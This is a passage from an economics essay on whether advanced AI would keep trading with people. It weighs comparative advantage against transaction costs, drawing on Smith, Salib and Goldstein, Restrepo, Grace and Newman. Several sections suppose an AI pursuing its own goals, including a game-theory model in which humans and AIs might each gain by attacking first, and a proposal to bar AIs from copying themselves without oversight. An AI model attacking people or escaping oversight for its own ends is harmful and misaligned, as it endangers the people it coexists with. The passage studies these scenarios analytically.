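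Williamson's theory can be tested because it predicts which inputs firms will make themselves. If carmakers usually bought their most specialised parts and made their own standard bolts, that would count against it. Some of its predictions have failed. One study of British manufacturing found that firms were less likely to own their suppliers when the suppliers' work was research-intensive, which is the opposite of what the theory implies. Lafontaine and Slade note that this result fits the rival theory about ownership well, because taking over a supplier can weaken its incentive to invest. In naval shipbuilding, the simplest and the most complex work was more likely to stay in-house than work of middling complexity.

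With two theories, though, an economist who sees the result first can choose whichever one fits. Researchers can avoid this by measuring or predicting the transaction cost without using the decision it is supposed to explain. They could count the hours a company's staff spend negotiating and checking, or rank parts by how specialised they are before finding out who makes them.

Ranking can show that a company is more likely to make one part than another, but it doesn't give the dollar cost of buying either. Predicting what a firm will do with a new kind of input or trading partner requires knowing that cost and what it would cost the firm to do the work itself.

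### Doing it yourself also costs something

A firm that makes an input has to pay for both production and management, so high transaction costs alone are not enough to justify making it.

Some of the management cost comes from *hand-offs*, in which one worker or system passes unfinished work to another. Hand-offs take time even within a company, whether between two departments or between a person and an AI system. A firm that brings work in-house avoids negotiating with a supplier, but someone still has to explain the job and check the result.

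A firm that makes its own parts may also lose economies of scale. Suppose a machine that makes bolts costs $1 million a year and can produce 50 million of them, but a carmaker needs only 5 million. A supplier with ten such customers needs $100,000 from each to cover the machine, while a carmaker with its own machine pays the full $1 million. Even if dealing with the supplier costs $500,000 a year, the carmaker saves $400,000 by buying bolts, before allowing for the supplier's profit. If it had its own machine, it could try to sell the spare bolts to other carmakers, but it would then have to pay the transaction costs of running a bolt business.

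The door panels are different because nobody else can use the dies, which cost $600,000 whoever buys them. A firm therefore has two reasons to make a specialised input in-house, because the danger of hold-up is greater and it would gain less from sharing equipment with other customers. The make-or-buy studies are harder to interpret as a result, since firms that make specialised parts themselves could be doing so for either reason.

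Employees may also have less reason to work hard than an independent supplier does. An employee on a fixed wage earns the same in a good month as in a bad one, at least in the short run, while an independent contractor keeps whatever is left after paying the costs. Lafontaine and Slade set out a simple model of this trade-off for a manufacturer and a retailer. The share of the shop's results that the retailer should keep is

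*s* = *b*² / (*a*² + *b*² + *v*),

where *b* is the amount that extra effort by the retailer adds to the results, *a* is the same for the manufacturer, and *v* is larger when sales are more variable or the retailer dislikes risk more. If their efforts matter equally and there is no risk, the retailer should keep half. If the retailer's effort matters twice as much (*b* = 2 and *a* = 1), he should keep four fifths. A salaried shop manager keeps none of it, so company ownership becomes less attractive as the retailer's effort becomes more important.

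Studies of franchising mostly support this. Companies leave more outlets to franchisees, who run them as independent businesses, when the franchisee's effort matters more. They own more themselves when the brand is more valuable, because the company's own contribution then matters more. But the model wrongly predicts that more variable sales will favour company ownership, since a salary protects the manager from bad months. The studies find more franchising where sales vary more. Lafontaine and Slade suggest that independent owners are better at adapting to unpredictable demand. That is plausible, but they proposed it to explain a result they already knew, and few studies have tested the underlying theory directly.

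Franchising also increases when a company's outlets are more spread out. One explanation is that distance raises the cost of organising work inside a firm, as Coase predicted decades before this evidence appeared.

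## The case that people and machines would go on trading

A firm has to choose what to make and what to buy because its staff and equipment can't do everything at once. The case for lasting trade between people and AI is that machines would face the same limit. Its main supporters grant that machines could one day do every job better than people, but argue that machines would still have too little capacity to do all the work, so somebody would gain by leaving part of it to people.

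### The doctor and the engineer

In a widely discussed version of the argument, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task. He still thinks it possible, and perhaps even likely, that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. He starts from a textbook case like Alice and Betty's, in which a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway.

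Smith's 2026 reposting of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* explains that the essay's claim was conditional, though many readers took it as a promise: comparative advantage protects people's jobs if something limits the total amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. The venture capitalist is limited by the hours in his day. Smith suggests that the limit for AI is computing power, or *compute*. An AI system needs compute every time it runs, the world has only so much at any moment, and human brains and muscles need none. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* draws the same contrast between people, who are short of time, and AI, which is short of compute.

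In Smith's main example, the compute that runs an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment produces $1,000 of value. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour. But the same compute could produce $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. If the compute goes to engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the human doctor can produce at something else, which Smith assumes is much less than $200. So she keeps her job, even though the AI produces five times as much value in an appointment.

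Smith also expects people to be paid well. If AI raised output to $10 million a year per person, he argues, customers would happily spend $300 on a haircut or $2,000 on a doctor's appointment. But comparative advantage alone doesn't establish this. As *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues, it implies that some human work stays valuable, but it implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

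Smith assumes throughout the essay that people own the AI and collect its profits. He lists AI coming to own itself as one possibility worth worrying about.

### An AI that looks for prime numbers

Salib and Goldstein drop that assumption and ask whether an AI pursuing its own goals would still want to hire people. They first consider whether people might stay better than AI at some jobs. Human hands may remain better than robots at delicate work, and good training data may be hard to find for some tasks. An AI trained on human writing might also come to prefer that people do certain things. Salib and Goldstein expect these advantages to last longer than many people think, but not forever.

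People also own things that an AI would want, such as computers, but trade in existing property ends once everything belongs to whoever values it most. For trade to last, people have to keep selling their work.

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It is better than people at everything this requires, including looking after its own hardware. But any capacity it uses to steer repair robots around its server racks is unavailable for finding primes. It may do better to hire a person to tend the servers in exchange for something it can produce using little capacity, such as the formula for a vaccine.

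This works under two conditions. The AI must be short of some resource that human work uses little or none of. It must also lose a lot when it diverts one more unit of that resource from its best use. The prime-seeking AI easily meets the second condition, because there are infinitely many primes, so it always has a use for another chip. An AI whose only goal was to catalogue the beetles in a museum would eventually finish, and it could then use its spare chips to tend the servers without setting back that goal.

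Because of the first condition, it matters which resource is scarce. People don't need computer chips to live, but they need energy. Suppose that repairing a server takes the AI one hour of chip time and 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A human technician uses no chip time, but keeping him fed, housed and warm takes 10 kilowatt-hours per repair. If an hour of chip time is worth $5 and a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents, the AI's own repair costs $5.20, while the technician needs only $1 worth of energy. Any wage between those two figures would benefit both. If chip time is worth only 5 cents an hour and a kilowatt-hour costs $2, the AI's repair costs $4.05, while the technician needs $20 worth of energy. The AI gains from hiring him only if the chip time he frees is worth more than the extra energy he needs.

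Smith reaches the same conclusion using the example of horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but keeping horses took city land for stables and people's time for their care. Once motor vehicles arrived, that land and time had more profitable uses.

Salib and Goldstein argue that more powerful AI could have more reason to trade. The better an AI becomes at finding primes, the more it loses by doing anything else. A very capable AI that was short of energy might help build fusion reactors, after which chips could become the scarce resource again. The argument fails only for an AI with so much of every resource that it never has to choose between tasks. But the order of events matters a great deal, because an AI that is short of energy has no reason to share it with people before any fusion reactors are running.

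### Deals that both sides can rely on

A repair that would benefit both the technician and the AI may never happen if neither trusts the other to keep the bargain. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a sale in which buyer and seller each get 1 if there is no deal and 3 if both keep their word. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller who keeps both the money and the goods also gets 5. Whatever the other does, each is better off cheating, so they don't trade. If a court will enforce the contract, whoever cheats gets only 2, and both do best by keeping their word.

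This is why Salib and Goldstein would let AIs contract, own property and sue, as companies already can. Without property rights, an AI couldn't keep what it earned. The right to sue matters because someone who is free to destroy an AI can present a threat as an offer. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Lenders couldn't recover what an imprisoned merchant owed them, so foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants.

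Salib and Goldstein fear that without these rights, people and AIs might each do best by attacking first. A treaty wouldn't help, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to hear the case. But a court can enforce each small trade. In their model, a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends the game, while an honest trade is worth 3 to each side and can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it could have by attacking.

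These numbers are only illustrative, and the model ignores discounting, which is the practice of valuing a future gain less than the same gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But the pace of trade would matter too. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the trades are worth more than 5,000 in total only if there are more than about 80 a year. At a slower pace, even trading forever isn't enough. If transaction costs take half the gain from each trade, the required number doubles to about 160 a year, so peace through trade depends on transaction costs being low and trades being frequent.

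Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even with enough trade, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. They think granting the rights would help by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate.

### Wages measured in compute

How much would the server technician earn? Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, offers an answer from a model of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the work people can do. In the model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

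*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is the number of hours people spend on it, *Q* is the compute that machines spend on it, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one hour of human work. AGI means that *α* is finite for every kind of work, so machines could do all of it if they had enough compute. The total supply of compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, from *supplementary* work, which might include hospitality, crafts and academic economics. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, but it can't keep growing without more bottleneck work unless that work becomes ever more valuable. As compute grows, machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

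Once machines do some of a job, a person who does it earns the value of the compute she saves. Suppose replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 50 units of compute, and each unit could produce 60 cents' worth of output elsewhere. Her wage would be $30 an hour, because employers would use machines if it were higher and compete to hire her if it were lower. People in supplementary jobs that machines don't do earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, since otherwise employers would automate those jobs too.

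Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, some workers could form a "no-AGI zone", produce as they used to and earn more. Some individuals could still lose, and the argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, it would have to outbid the machine economy for them. Total output would grow with compute, so workers' share of income would fall towards zero. Restrepo observes that in the AGI world "we would not be missed" if we stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse if half of us did.

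The machine side of this economy is so large that people are like Deardorff's small country, which gets all the gains from trade. The owners of compute do equally well whether they hire the nurse or run a machine instead.

That makes the cost of dealing important, and the model doesn't include one. The equation adds human work to machine work without subtracting anything for finding the nurse, explaining the job or checking what she did. If dealing with her took *k* units of compute for each hour of her work, she would save only *α* − *k* units. The whole cost would come out of her pay, because the owners gain nothing from hiring her even without it. At 10 units, her wage would fall from $30 to $24, and at 50 units she would not be worth hiring at any wage.

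If managing a nurse takes 60 units of compute and her work saves only 50, she isn't worth hiring however scarce compute becomes, unless a person can manage her more cheaply. When the price of compute doubles, the value of the compute she saves doubles, but so does the cost of managing her.

Transaction costs would also change which jobs people should do. In Restrepo's model, the nurse chooses the work that saves the most compute. But a job that saves 50 units and takes 30 units to explain and check is worth less to her than one that saves 35 and takes 5.

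### Why people don't hire ants

People sometimes object to the idea of trade with advanced AI by saying that we don't trade with ants, implying that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything to offer and that we could take anything they did have. Grace (2023), writing on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, thinks this is the wrong explanation for why we don't trade with them. Ants could do many useful things, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, carrying glue into cracks, or sniffing out explosives. We could kill ants and take their crumbs, but we couldn't force them to do most of this work.

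Grace estimates what it would cost to hire a million ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million eat about 2 kilograms, which would cost around $3 if they were paid in something like sugar. She raises this to $5 in case they need more to stop foraging for themselves. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass, and if it takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, it moves about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour.

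The estimate favors the ants, since crumbs are more scattered than a carcass and some customers would object to a million ants in the cafeteria. But Grace chose a task at which ants have relatively little advantage over people, and they have a much greater one inside a pipe.

Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, and even if we could, an ant might not remember a promise for five minutes. Very simple communication would be enough for some deals. If we could tell the ants in a kitchen that leaving would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. The difficulty of explaining this prevents a trade that would save perhaps $30 a day. AI can already talk to us, so Grace concludes that this obstacle won't apply between people and AI. She doubts that an AI would need to share all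 its concepts with us to make a useful deal.

Her argument shows that a large gap in power or intelligence doesn't by itself rule out trade, but not that dealing with people would be worth an AI's time and effort. Being able to talk to someone removes one very large obstacle, but a customer who speaks perfect English can still spend all afternoon explaining to a builder what kind of kitchen they want.

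Grace also concedes that ants can do many things people can't, while at some point people may have no such advantage over AI. We may then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if we could talk to them. An AI might even go on trading with ants after it stopped trading with people, since it would probably be better than us at working out how to communicate with them. She thinks people could stay useful in various niches for a while, because AI may become very powerful before it can do everything.

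People also get some work out of ants without making a deal. Grace mentions that farmers have used them against pests since about the year 400. The farmer puts the ants where their usual behavior is useful to him, and he doesn't have to explain anything or keep a promise. An AI could make use of people in the same way, but that wouldn't be the kind of trade Salib and Goldstein hope for.

### Copies still need chips

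Alice has to choose between legal work and her tax return because there is only one of her, but an AI that is short of time can copy itself. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues more generally that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that break down with very capable AI. One of these assumptions seems to be that each worker has a fixed supply of time.

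Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs probably won't be short of time, but reply that they can still run out of hardware, since every copy needs a chip and electricity to run. To keep people safe, they would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight. This rule could also help keep AI labour scarce, though that is not their reason for it.

For now, compute is expensive. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees* that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said AI cost more than human workers. This is weak evidence that compute is scarce, since a company can have a large computing bill because it uses a lot of compute, even if each unit is not expensive. Catanzaro is also in charge of applied deep learning, which is not typical office work.

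Restrepo's figures allow a rougher but broader comparison. Citing an estimate for 2023, he puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and he puts a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Together, the computers would match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that pace, matching eight billion brains would take roughly 25 to 40 years, though the boom in data centres could make it much sooner. Machines may not need a brain's worth of computation to do a person's job, so this comparison probably overstates how scarce AI labour is. Restrepo also cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, at which point human brainpower would be a negligible share of the total.

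Smith argues that "no amount of physical abundance" would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He reasons that more AI makes society richer, that richer people want more of everything, and that their spending raises the value of AI's best uses. He concludes that the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising without limit.

Smith's own example shows that this claim is too strong. The AI doctor produces $800 more than the human doctor. If she has nothing else to do, the AI should get the appointment once the compute's best remaining use is worth less than $800. The first engineering projects may be worth $2,000 each, but later ones may be worth less, and with enough compute the owners will eventually reach jobs worth $700. Whether the human doctor keeps the appointment therefore depends less on the most valuable use of AI than on the least valuable use that still gets compute.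 New wealth may create valuable uses faster than new chips can supply them, as Smith expects, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it.

Restrepo's model gives Smith only partial support. When a shortage of compute limits automation, the value of each extra unit falls as compute grows but settles above zero, so wages don't vanish, but they don't keep rising without limit either. Workers do better in a second version of the model, in which machines also do scientific research and new technology raises the value of both compute and human work. Under Restrepo's equations, if compute grew by 20% a year and technology by 10%, output would grow by 30% and wages by 10%. Workers would get steadily richer, but their share of income would still shrink towards zero.

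The two arguments also differ on whether enough poor work can equal good work. In Restrepo's equation, a doctor who gets through a fifth as much work as the AI is worth a fifth of the compute it uses, so she can always find work at some wage. In Smith's example, her appointment is worth less to the patient than the AI's, and five poor diagnoses may not add up to one good one. Suppose an AI appointment is worth $1,000 to the patient and hers is worth $200. If the compute for the AI appointment costs $900, the patient gains $100 by using it, so the doctor can charge at most $100. If the compute costs $800, she would have to work for nothing. Restrepo's version seems more plausible for sweeping floors, and Smith's for medicine.

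The argument also depends on which resource stays scarce. A shortage of either chips or power would limit the number of AI copies, but only a shortage of chips gives an AI a reason to hire people. Smith thinks chips are the likelier limit. He cites Rock's Law, the rule that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices haven't changed much over time, so he infers that something other than energy makes chips hard to produce. That is reasonable evidence about the past, but a more expensive factory can also make far more computing power, and AIs that can do all human work could presumably help build factories too. If they removed the other obstacles, energy could become the main limit on how many chips they made and ran.

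Governments could also keep AI labour scarce on purpose. Smith's 2026 preface calls for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need, though perhaps not the hard cap proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders. Such laws would protect people's energy supply and help keep their work in demand, but society would lose whatever the unbuilt data centres would have produced. The more valuable AI became, the more its owners would gain by getting around the limit or building in a country without one.

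## The case that machines would do the work themselves

A shortage of chips gives an AI a reason to hand work to people only if handing it over takes less chip time than doing it. Some critics think handing work over often wouldn't save chip time.

Steve Newman makes this argument in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, his reply to Noah Smith. He expects that an AI will do many jobs in less time than he would need to explain them to a person, and he would also have to find the right person and agree on a price. People on internet forums had already argued, similarly, that a far more capable AI might use more resources sending a request to slow-thinking people and taking in the answer than it would use doing the job itself.

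Newman considers a human customer who can hire either an AI or a person. The customer has to explain the job to either one, and the explaining uses his own time rather than the AI's. Suppose his time is worth $60 an hour. A person who charges $200 and needs half an hour of explanation costs him $230. The AI needs only one minute of explanation, which costs him $1, so he should still hire the person if the AI charges more than $229. One of Newman's readers replied that AI will be in such demand for fusion research and curing disease that its owners will charge enormous sums for anything else, and the time a customer saves on explaining won't make up for the price. That is a good reply if compute stays as scarce as Smith expects.

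Hiring a person may not be worthwhile for an AI, because the AI would have to spend its own valuable time explaining the job. Daniel Filan made this argument to Peter Salib in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a June 2025 episode of Filan's podcast on AI risk. They were discussing an AI that hires someone to look after its servers so that it can spend its time finding prime numbers. Filan suggested that such an AI would have thoughts too complex for a person to understand, and would have to simplify them before it could give any instructions. Even sweeping around the server racks could be hard to explain if the AI had optimised them so heavily that the sweeper must never touch some parts, and can touch others with one kind of broom but not another. The AI might then find it easier to do the sweeping itself.

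Salib agreed. "Transaction costs are a thing and they prevent trades," he said, and he would love to know more about when to expect this. The version of the article he and Goldstein published in 2026 still gives only two conditions for lasting trade, one about which resource is scarce and one about how much the AI loses by diverting it. Neither concerns the cost of dealing with people. Salib and Goldstein do mention transaction costs when they discuss deals that no court will enforce, and say that bargaining over those wouldn't be worth the effort.

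The gain from hiring someone to repair a server can be small. In the earlier repair example, the AI and the technician had $4.20 to share. If chip time costs $5 an hour, about 50 minutes of dealing with the technician would use up that gain.

Filan's example assumes that the AI has already built racks that people find baffling. An AI that expected to hire people could choose a simpler design. That design would perform somewhat worse, and the AI would have to weigh that loss against what it saved on all the work it handed over.

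### How much explaining a job can bear

None of these writers gives a formula, but the first section's rule for hiring supplies one. Let *v* be the value of an hour of the machine's computing time in its best other use. The job would take the machine *a* hours, dealing with a person would take it *h* hours, and the person charges a fee *f*. (The first section used *h* for the length of the job, but here it is the overhead.) Doing the job costs the machine *va*, and hiring someone costs it *f* + *vh*. Hiring therefore pays only if

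*f* < *v*(*a* − *h*).

If *h* is at least as large as *a*, no fee is low enough, not even zero. As with Restrepo's nurse, a rise in *v* doesn't help, because it also makes the overhead more expensive.

This limits what governments could achieve by keeping AI scarce. In their email exchange *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman and Smith (2024) agree that a legal limit on AI would protect jobs as well as a natural one would. Newman had asked why a ruler who cared only about material wealth would feed and house inefficient workers when he could put the same resources into chip factories. Smith replied that governments could prevent this with a single rule limiting the energy that goes to data centres. Neither mentions the cost of dealing with people. A limit on energy would raise *v*, which would help people who compete with AI for human customers, but it would give an AI no reason to hire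 anyone whose work took the AI longer to arrange than to do itself.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the person succeeds with probability *q*, and the machine redoes any failed job itself. It then saves *a* hours only when the person succeeds, but it spends *h* hours either way, so hiring pays only if

*f* < *v*(*qa* − *h*).

Take Alice again, who gives up $500 if she does her own tax return. If dealing with Betty takes her three minutes, hiring Betty for $300 leaves her $150 ahead. If Betty gets one return in ten wrong, Alice is $100 ahead on average. She breaks even when Betty succeeds 70% of the time. Without the three minutes of overhead, she would break even at 60%.

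If Alice pays only for correct returns, she gains on average as long as Betty succeeds more than a quarter of the time. But Betty would then go unpaid whenever she fails, so she would want a higher fee for the returns she gets right.

All of this assumes that Alice can check whether the return is right within the three minutes. Some work is much quicker to check than to do. A machine that asks someone to find the factors of a large number can check the answer by multiplying them together. But if the only way to check the total of a column of figures is to add it up again, a machine that checks every total saves nothing. It could check a sample instead and accept that some errors will get through.

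### Faster at everything except explaining

Now suppose Alice becomes faster at all her work, including tax returns, but still needs three minutes to deal with Betty. Her clients still pay the same for each piece of work, so if she works *k* times as fast, her hour is worth *k* times as much. Doing her own tax return still costs her $500, because it takes less time but each minute is worth more. Hiring Betty therefore still saves her $200 before overhead, but the overhead starts at $50 and grows in proportion to *k*.

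| Alice's speed (*k*) | Time to do the return | Value of her hour | Cost of three minutes with Betty | Most she would pay Betty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 minutes | $1,000 | $50 | $450 |
| 2 | 15 minutes | $2,000 | $100 | $400 |
| 4 | 7½ minutes | $4,000 | $200 | $300 |
| 8 | 3¾ minutes | $8,000 | $400 | $100 |
| 10 | 3 minutes | $10,000 | $500 | $0 |

At a fee of $300, the deal ends when Alice is four times as fast. If Betty would accept $200, it lasts until Alice is six times as fast. Once Alice is ten times as fast, she can finish the return in the time it takes to deal with Betty, so she wouldn't hire Betty even for free.

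But if Alice also gets faster at dealing with Betty, she stays $150 ahead however fast she becomes. At four times her old speed, she needs only 45 seconds, which still costs her $50.

Salib told Filan that in the prime-number example, a more capable AI would have reason to trade with people for longer. His version of Alice bills $2,000 an hour but still takes half an hour to do her tax return. She could spend up to 21 minutes dealing with Betty before it made more sense to do the return herself, compared with 12 minutes for the Alice who bills $1,000. So Salib is right about an AI that gets better only at its most valuable task. But an AI that gets faster at everything also needs less time for the dull jobs it would hand to people.

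### Costs that take a share of the work

Another argument from the forums is that the machines' absolute advantage could become so large that transaction costs exceed any gain from trade. This is true of a fixed overhead like Alice's three minutes, but not of a cost that takes a share of whatever the two sides exchange.

The shipping losses in the model by Dornbusch and colleagues are a proportional cost. If people and machines are the model's two countries, and machines are 100 times as fast as people at finding primes and 10 times as fast at tending servers, the ratio between the machines' two advantages is ten. When a fifth of every shipment is lost, trade is worthwhile if this ratio is above about 1.56, so the two sides trade. If the machines become 1,000 times faster at both jobs, they are 100,000 times as fast as people at finding primes and 10,000 times as fast at tending servers.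 Trade is still worthwhile because the ratio is still ten.

The result follows from Dornbusch and colleagues' conditions for when each country exports a good, because a speed-up that applies equally to every job cancels out of the comparison. They don't combine shipping losses with a general speed-up, but they do work out what a general speed-up abroad does when nothing is lost in transit. The home country's wage falls relative to the foreign wage, but by less than foreign productivity rises, so its workers can buy more than before. They also produce a narrower range of goods. For people, that would mean fewer kinds of work and a higher standard of living. But labour is the only input in the model, so the two countries never compete for land or energy.

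It therefore matters whether the costs of machines dealing with people are mostly proportional or mostly fixed. Taxes and commissions are roughly proportional. So are simple failures, since a technician who fails at a tenth of his repairs loses the machine a tenth of the chip time he would otherwise have saved, whatever that time is worth. Finding someone and agreeing terms are closer to fixed. Explaining the job falls in between, because a bigger job usually takes longer to explain, but rarely in proportion. A machine that wanted to hire people could spread the fixed costs by handing over work in larger pieces.

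### Hiring someone for longer

A master weaver doesn't explain each bobbin to his apprentice, and an AI could likewise teach a technician once and keep him on for years. If the teaching takes *H* hours of the machine's time and the technician then does *n* jobs, hiring him pays if

*f* < *v*(*a* − *h* − *H*/*n*),

where *h* is now only the overhead on each separate job.

Suppose chip time is worth $5 an hour and a repair would take the AI an hour, leaving electricity aside. Teaching a technician takes 50 hours of chip time, or $250. After that, he charges $2 a repair, and instructing and checking him takes six minutes of chip time for each repair, or 50 cents. The AI saves $2.50 on each repair and recovers the $250 after 100 of them.

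If the AI becomes ten times as fast at everything except dealing with the technician, its chip time is worth $50 an hour. It could do a repair itself in six minutes, which would still cost $5, but the six minutes it spends dealing with the technician on each repair would also cost $5. That leaves nothing to pay him with, however many repairs he does. A long job spreads the cost of teaching him over more repairs, but it doesn't by itself reduce the cost of dealing with him on each one.

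The AI may be able to reduce that overhead too, by leaving an experienced technician alone most of the time, which is much like employment as Coase described it. If it looks at only one repair in ten, the average overhead falls back to 50 cents and the AI again saves $2.50 a repair. The teaching would still take 50 hours, now worth $2,500, so the AI would need 1,000 repairs to recover that cost.

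Whether a job lasts for 1,000 repairs depends on how often it changes. Newman argues that if AI improves rapidly, jobs might change too quickly for people to keep up. If the AI redesigned its racks after every 800 repairs and had to start the teaching again, it would never recover the cost. The faster an AI improves, the more often it will probably redesign things, so progress could both raise the cost of teaching and shorten the time to recover it. A technician who knew the old racks would presumably learn the new ones more quickly, but perhaps not quickly enough for the AI to recover the cost.

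A long relationship also makes a deal easier to enforce. Filan told Salib that someone had stolen his phone in Britain, and that pursuing the matter there would cost more than the phone was worth. Many ordinary purchases are too small for a court case, and Filan thinks sellers stay honest largely because of their reputations. Salib agreed that reputation matters, especially between people who expect to deal again, but he thinks it depends partly on the law. A company like Apple would struggle if it couldn't enforce a large contract or stop someone from emptying its bank account. An AI and a technician who deal with each other every day could settle most small problems by threatening to end the arrangement, and would need a court only for the big ones.

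The drawback is hold-up, the problem the carmaker had with its supplier of door panels. Once the AI in the original example has spent $250 teaching the technician, it is better off keeping him at any fee below $4.50 than doing the repairs itself. If he raises his fee from $2 to $4, the AI saves only 50 cents a repair and needs 500 repairs to recover the $250. It could train a second technician as a rival, but it would have to pay for the teaching twice. An AI that expected the technician to raise his fee might not train anyone.

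### Letting a cheaper machine do the explaining

Alice could have an assistant deal with Betty for her. When Alice works at ten times her old speed, three minutes of her time cost $500. Suppose the assistant costs $20 an hour and needs half an hour. That costs $10, plus about $17 for the six seconds Alice spends instructing it. The overhead falls from $500 to about $27, and she is $173 ahead if she hires Betty for $300.

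A powerful AI could have a smaller AI model, which needs much less computing power, explain tasks to human workers and check the results. It could run the smaller model on old chips that are no longer much use for its main work. A human manager could also do the explaining and checking, without using any chips. If these tasks are the only obstacles to hiring people, delegating them removes much of the difficulty.

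But if the assistant is good enough to deal with Betty, it may be good enough to do the tax return. Suppose it would need five hours, ten times as long as Alice once took. At $20 an hour, that comes to $100. Hiring Betty would still take $10 worth of the assistant's time, so she can't charge more than $90. Alice's very high hourly rate no longer lets Betty charge a high fee, because Betty now competes with the cheapest machine that can do the work.

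The arrangement therefore helps people mainly with jobs that a cheap machine can explain and check but can't do for a similar price. There may be many such jobs. A foreman can see that a wall is crooked without being able to lay bricks, and software can talk a technician through a repair without having hands. But the debate starts from the assumption that machines will eventually do everything better than people. If the cheaper machines and their robots also become good enough to do these jobs, Betty will be protected only by the fact that even cheap machines are worth more doing other work.

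Adding a manager also adds a hand-off. If the AI's instructions reach the manager correctly 95% of the time, and the manager passes them on correctly 95% of the time, the technician gets the right instructions only about 90% of the time. When he gets the wrong ones and breaks something, somebody also has to spend time working out which of the three made the mistake.

### Waiting uses no chips, but it can still be expensive

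A technician may need an hour to read instructions that an AI wrote in a second, but the AI can go back to finding primes while he reads. People's slowness makes the job take longer, but doesn't necessarily make it use more computing power. The AI does need computing power to write the instructions, answer questions and check the result, but if it got faster at everything else, it would probably get faster at those too. It would then be like the Alice who also gets faster at dealing with Betty, and who always finds it worthwhile to hire her.

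This seems to me the most convincing reply to Newman and Filan, but it leaves out the harm from getting the result late, which varies greatly from job to job.

Suppose a server with eight chips breaks down. With chip time at $5 an hour, the AI loses $40 for every hour the server is down. If a technician would get it running five hours later than a robot would, the delay costs $200, far more than the $5 of chip time he saves. The AI loses nothing by waiting for someone to sweep the floor, because it can book a sweeper weeks ahead. It could keep a technician on site to shorten repair delays, but it would then have to pay him for the hours when nothing was broken.

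Delay also matters more when other work has to wait for the result. Suppose a project has 100 steps that have to happen in order, and each takes a machine one minute. The machine alone finishes in 100 minutes. If a person does one step and takes an eight-hour working day, the project takes 579 minutes, nearly six times as long. If the machine were ten times as fast, it could finish alone in ten minutes, and having the person do one step would make the project take about 49 times as long.

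An AI with plenty of other projects may lose little when people slow one down, since its chips stay busy either way. But an AI racing a rival to finish a particular project would probably keep people out of it, because the delay would matter a great deal.

### When mistakes cost more than time

The only loss considered so far from a failed job is the time the machine takes to do it again. Newman points out that most jobs also use something valuable, and that an AI may get a better result from it than a person would. He wouldn't want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and he doubts that companies would let people drive delivery vans once AI drivers were much safer.

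If a failure also does damage worth *d*, the condition becomes

*f* < *v*(*qa* − *h*) − (1 − *q*)*d*.

The last term can easily be the largest. Suppose a technician repairing a $200,000 server is more likely to wreck it than the AI's robot is, by one chance in 10,000. The extra risk costs $20 a repair, four times the value of the chip time he saves. For work on expensive equipment, a small difference in reliability can therefore rule people out even if explaining the job costs nothing. The difference matters much less for sweeping a corridor, where a mistake is unlikely to do much damage.

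The AI could ask the technician to accept liability for any damage. That would give him a reason to be careful, but someone who earns $2 a repair can't pay for a $200,000 server. He would need insurance, and an insurer would charge at least $20 a repair to cover the average loss. He would have to add that to his fee, so the AI would still pay for the risk.

The law could also leave the loss with the AI from the start. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be able to sue people who harm them on purpose, but they suggest that AIs may not need a right to sue over carelessness. If AIs are extremely good at taking precautions, it might be efficient for them to protect themselves. Without that right, an AI employer would bear the cost of a careless repair unless its contract said otherwise. It would have to supervise the technician more closely, which would raise *h*, or do the repair itself.

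### An end that both sides can see coming

The cost of dealing with people could also affect whether trade keeps the peace. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on both sides expecting that trade could go on indefinitely. Salib told Filan that if both could predict a date in the near future when the gains would run out, they would probably expect to fight at that point. Each would then want to attack first, and repeating this reasoning would bring the conflict forward to the present.

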